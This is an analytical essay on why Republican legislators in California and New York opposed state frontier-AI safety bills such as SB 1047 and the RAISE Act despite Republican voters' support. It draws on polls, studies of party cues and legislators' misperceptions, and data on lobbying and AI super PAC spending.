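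Voters don't seem to connect AI regulation strongly with either party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 22% of both Democrats and Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled it about the same as Donald Trump. Only 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans thought so about immigration. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, 23% of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, while most trusted neither or didn't know.

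Experiments show that a party cue can change which policy people support. In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge either a generous or a strict welfare programme. Without a cue, they preferred the programme that matched their ideology. When he told them which party supported it, they followed their party, even if liberals had to back the strict programme or conservatives the generous one.

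*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes a 2016 study in which Kevin Mullinix used a similar reversal. Some participants read that each party supported its usual side of a policy, some read the opposite, and some read no endorsement. Mullinix also varied how polarised the parties seemed and how important the issue was to the participant, making 20 conditions. Reversing the endorsements helps show whether people are following their party or their own opinion, since a Republican who supports a policy that Republicans usually support could be doing either.

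Cues don't make people ignore arguments, though. In a study of 24 issues and about 4,500 Americans, published in 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand found that a cue from Trump or Joe Biden often moved his party's supporters more than an argument did. But the arguments persuaded those supporters about as well when their leader's cue opposed the argument as when they saw no cue.

In a randomised poll by POLITICO and the polling firm Public First, the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in taxes for a bill Trump endorsed, according to Particle News' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. Endorsements from other Republican politicians had a smaller effect. Trump's effect is large, but it concerns taxes, and respondents only imagined paying them.

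Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on AI policy. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (2026), a study registered for August to November 2026, comes fairly close. Its participants reflect on an aspect of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 among four organisations concerned with different effects of AI. This tests which identity people use when they think about AI, but not whether they adopt a party's position on it.

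Demand Progress's poll gives a rough idea of what might happen. It first asked whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, without mentioning the parties. Later questions described a fight in Congress between Republicans who wanted to block such laws through the annual defence bill and Democrats who didn't:

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
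| States should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 57% | 47% | 10 |
| The defence bill should not block state AI laws | 65% | 32% | 33 |
| Democrats should refuse to support the defence bill if it does | 71% | 18% | 53 |
| Republicans would be more to blame for a delay | 79% | 16% | 63 |

*Source: Demand Progress.*

The questions differ in more than their party labels, so this isn't an experiment. The second also included each party's arguments, and the last is about blame rather than AI. But the second is still about whether to block state laws, and its gap was more than three times as wide as the first's. Republican voters might have been less supportive of SB 1047 if pollsters had told them how their representatives were voting.

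Opposition to data centres is the best reason to doubt that voters will simply follow their leaders on AI. Trump promoted data centres loudly before the 2026 elections, yet 52% of Republicans opposed building them in their own communities that August, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), even among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, only 29% would support one within 10 miles of home and 40% would oppose it.

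In the same poll, though, nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Perhaps they were more willing to follow Trump on distant questions, such as what AI companies should do or how safe frontier models are, than on noise near their homes and their electricity bills.

Republicans also hear different views on AI from different leaders. The Republican senator Josh Hawley has said that AI is working "against the working man". *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Institute for Family Studies, reports that 44% of voters agreed with Hawley's statement. Of the statements by prominent people that the institute tested, voters agreed least with one by Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who opposes strict regulation.

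Republicans show some signs of warming to AI itself. The share more concerned than excited about it fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, while the Democratic share rose from 46% to 51%, according to the Pew Research Center (2025). In a May 2026 poll by Axios (2026) and Harris, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured some Republicans. But the party gap in the University of Maryland's repeated questions narrowed between 2024 and 2026, when it should have widened if voters were also learning their parties' positions on regulation.

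### Do politicians misread their constituents?

Republican legislators may have thought they were voting as their constituents wanted. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014, asking what percentage of people in their district held a given view on policies such as same-sex marriage and universal health care. They compared the guesses with estimates of actual opinion, made by combining large national surveys with data on each district's population.

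The results, published in 2018, cover 3,765 politicians and nine issues. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were, and Republicans made the larger error. In an earlier analysis of health care and same-sex marriage, conservative politicians were wrong by more than 20 points on average. A legislator who made a 20-point error about a bill with 55% support would believe that only 35% of the district wanted it.

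Later studies found similar errors elsewhere but disagreed about their cause. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, most of whom also overestimated how conservative voters were. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira, however, studied unelected people in American politics, such as lobbyists and civil servants, and found no consistent conservative error. These people tended to assume the public agreed with them. If legislators did the same, a Republican who disliked SB 1047 would have underestimated its support, while a Democrat who liked it would have overestimated it.

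Researchers also dispute whether better information would help. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave a randomly chosen half of New Mexico's legislators the results of a poll on a spending proposal in their own districts. Those legislators voted more in line with local opinion than the rest. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 legislators a website showing their constituents' views, only 11% looked at it, and those who did judged those views no more accurately afterwards.

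No one appears to have asked legislators in California or New York what they thought their voters wanted on AI, so there is no direct evidence that they misjudged their voters. But they had reason to be confused. In August 2024, a Republican legislator in California could have read one poll showing 65% support for SB 1047 and another showing 28%, neither of which was a poll of their own district.

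Legislators could also have judged correctly what the voters they depend on want. Republicans in safe seats are more likely to lose a primary than a general election, and people who vote in Republican primaries may like regulation less than Republicans as a whole do. None of the polls on SB 1047 reported the views of primary voters.

### What can lobbying and campaign money explain?

Lobbyists talk to legislators regularly, while most voters never hear about the bills. Money can help organised groups get meetings. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, describing the attendees either as donors or simply as constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them when they were described as donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

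Lobbying may also be one reason politicians misjudge voters' views. In a survey of senior congressional staff, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information misjudged their constituents' views more.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 and promoted a poll and an economic study against it. In New York, a group of parents who supported the RAISE Act wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025 that some of the largest AI companies were waging an "aggressive lobbying campaign" against it, in a letter on the website of the Tech Oversight Project (2025). After Hochul signed the bill, the Tech Oversight Project credited the bill's authors with defeating "big-money opposition from Big Tech super PACs", groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Neither the letter nor the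 later statement shows that a legislator changed sides.

The largest AI super PACs arrived too late to influence most of the votes. The first, Leading the Future, favours light federal regulation. It launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and the company's investors, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. By then, California's legislature had passed SB 1047 and New York's had passed the RAISE Act. Only the last votes on SB 53 and the negotiations over Hochul's signing of the RAISE Act remained.

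A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules and has support from Anthropic and its chief executive. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor. Bores lost, although NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. The fight may still have frightened other legislators, since few of them could count on $15 million in support.

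Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 were elected, but many of them were in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. Candidates backed by Leading the Future also did not always agree with it. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

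Technology donors gave far more to Republicans than to Democrats in 2026. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. That could give Republicans a stronger reason to oppose AI bills. But Elon Musk, who spent $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas alone, had backed SB 1047.

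Lobbying is a better explanation for why politicians might resist a popular bill than for why they would split by party. Companies lobbied Democrats as well, and the best-known opponents of SB 1047 were Democrats. Lobbying would explain the split only if Republicans were more receptive to it, which is plausible but unproven. Lobbying may also change what a bill requires without changing how anyone votes. Penalties in both SB 53 and the RAISE Act fell sharply before the bills became law, although in New York, Hochul's wish to match California's law could explain the reduction just as well.

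### Would voters punish anyone?

A legislator can safely ignore a majority that doesn't vote on the issue. In a 2012 study, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 state policies with public opinion and found that policy matched what most people wanted only about half the time. States were more likely to follow opinion on issues that mattered more to voters.

Three pollsters have asked how a politician's position on AI laws would affect people's votes:

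| Poll | Politician supports... | Respondents | More likely to vote for them | Less likely | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2024 | SB 1047 | All | 38% | 16% | 47% |
| AIPI, July 2024 | SB 1047 | Republicans | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Beacon, May 2025 | The RAISE Act | All | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Blocking state AI laws | All | 30% | 46% | 25% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Blocking state AI laws | Republicans | 35% | 40% | 25% |

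*Sources: AI Policy Institute; Shelter; Demand Progress. "Neither" is "no difference" for AIPI, "not sure" for Demand Progress and the remainder for Beacon.*

In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, the share of Republicans who would reward a supporter of SB 1047 was 5 points larger than the share who would punish one. The effective sample was only about 89 Republicans, so the margin of error on that lead is about 15 points. A Republican legislator who saw this result would have had no clear electoral reason to vote for or against the bill.

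Beacon's 64% looks like a much stronger incentive, but Shelter doesn't break it down by party, give the question or report how many people chose "no difference". AIPI gave respondents arguments from both sides, and nearly half said the bill wouldn't affect their vote. Demand Progress didn't offer that answer, which probably led some people to claim they would reward or punish a politician.

People are also bad at saying what would change their vote. Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock showed in 2021 that when pollsters ask whether something makes people more or less likely to support a politician, many respondents just report whether they like the thing they were asked about. A Democrat who already planned to vote for her party's candidate might say "more likely" because she approves of the RAISE Act. The 64% may therefore be little more than a second measure of the bill's popularity.

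In the 2026 elections, data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most Republicans opposed a new one in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Among people who voted Democratic for the House, 88% opposed a local data centre, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (2026). Fewer than three in ten of these voters called data centres crucial to their vote, compared with about six in ten for government corruption and for the cost of living.

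The Conversation's article argues that the issue did help Democrats. In the researchers' August survey, opponents of data centres planned to vote Democratic for the House by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This is still a correlation, and people who had turned against Trump for other reasons may also have turned against the data centres he promoted.

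Voters also seem to overstate how much a candidate's AI funding would affect their vote. Around three-quarters of voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, including about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from AI super PACs, according to Common Dreams (2026). Data for Progress ran the poll with an advocacy group that wants strong AI regulation. Most candidates the networks backed still won, though this is a weak test because some ran in safe seats. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* predicts that these voters will oppose Republicans who favour AI at the expense of safeguards, but the exit polls on data centres give reason to doubt that.

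Frontier AI bills probably matter even less to voters than data centres, which people can see and hear. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in Congress in 2026, while Bores lost his primary. Both ran as Democrats in heavily Democratic areas, so neither result shows what would happen to a Republican who supported such a bill.

Low salience explains how Republican legislators could vote against SB 1047 without much risk, but not why they wanted to, since voting for it would have carried little risk too. Salience may also have risen since 2024. By election day in 2026, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll quoted by NDTV Profit.

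### Did legislators judge the bills better than voters could?

Politicians can differ from voters and still represent them. Edmund Burke told his constituents in Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his effort. Legislators had the text of the bills, official analyses and testimony from both sides, while most of the voters who answered polls had a few sentences about the bills and perhaps half a minute to respond.

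The main polls on SB 1047 left out some important details, including the bill's size threshold, Newsom's objection to selecting models by size, and any realistic estimate of what compliance would cost. Someone might support safety tests in general and still agree with Newsom about this bill.

Republican legislators could also argue that their voters preferred a federal rule. When Demand Progress offered a choice, 46% of Republicans wanted a single national standard that states could not add to, and 38% wanted a national minimum that states could exceed. Among Democrats, 24% wanted the single standard and 61% wanted the minimum. The 23-point gap between the parties in support for a national minimum is much wider than the gap on whether states should be allowed to make AI laws at all.

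But Republicans' answers changed with the details. When the pollster described a federal standard with transparency requirements, 44% of Republicans would still let states go further and 40% would not. In May 2025, 68% of Republicans agreed that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI and technology because doing so could weaken online protections for children, according to Common Sense Media. When lawmakers in California and New York voted on their bills, there was no federal standard, so rejecting a state bill meant having no such rule, at least for a while.

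The University of Maryland's polls come closest to testing whether voters would change their minds if they knew more. Most Republicans still favoured AI regulation after the university briefed them. This counts against the idea that Republican support depends on ignorance, although the polls asked about federal proposals that were much simpler than a bill. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports a 7.9% response rate for the 2025 poll, so its respondents may also have been unusually interested in policy.

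A bill's strictness seems to explain only part of how legislators voted. California's SB 53 was milder than SB 1047 and won over several Assembly members who had opposed the earlier bill, but most Assembly Republicans still didn't vote for it. In New York, a strict bill passed the Senate with hardly any opposition.

Legislators also know better than voters what their party leaders and allies want, so knowing more doesn't free them from party loyalty. Zaller found that politically attentive citizens often divide more sharply than others because they, too, know better what their party's leaders want. A Republican legislator's vote against SB 1047 might reflect a careful reading of the bill or a good understanding of the party's position, and the vote alone can't show which.

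### Which explanations fit both states?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Democrats held 103 of the Assembly's 150 seats, so at least 16 of its 47 Republicans, about a third, must have voted yes. In California's Assembly, an eighth of Republicans voted for SB 1047 and a fifth voted for SB 53.

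A principled dislike of regulation can't explain this difference unless New York's Republicans had less of it. Misperception of voters' views can't explain it either unless New York's Republicans misjudged them less, which they may have done because Beacon published a very favourable poll three days before the vote. National party cues don't explain much either. House Republicans in Washington voted in May 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and New York's Republican senators still voted for a state AI law soon afterwards.

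Both states fit the idea that the issue had low salience and most voters hadn't learned their party's position. Legislators could then unite or divide without much public reaction, but that doesn't explain which they chose.

The timing of organised opposition might explain why politicians divide where voters do not. In California, open opposition to both bills came mostly near the end of the session. Opposition to SB 1047 grew as the industry's campaign became louder and the bill attracted national attention. In New York, the most public fight came after the legislature had voted, when companies and campaigners were trying to influence Hochul. Jacobson and colleagues describe a similar change over several years, in which agreement between the parties weakened as lobbying became better coordinated.

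This account is only a guess based on the order of events. It would be wrong if companies had lobbied New York's legislators as hard before June 2025 as they lobbied California's before August 2024. Both states require lobbyists to disclose their spending, so researchers could compare those records with the dates of the votes.
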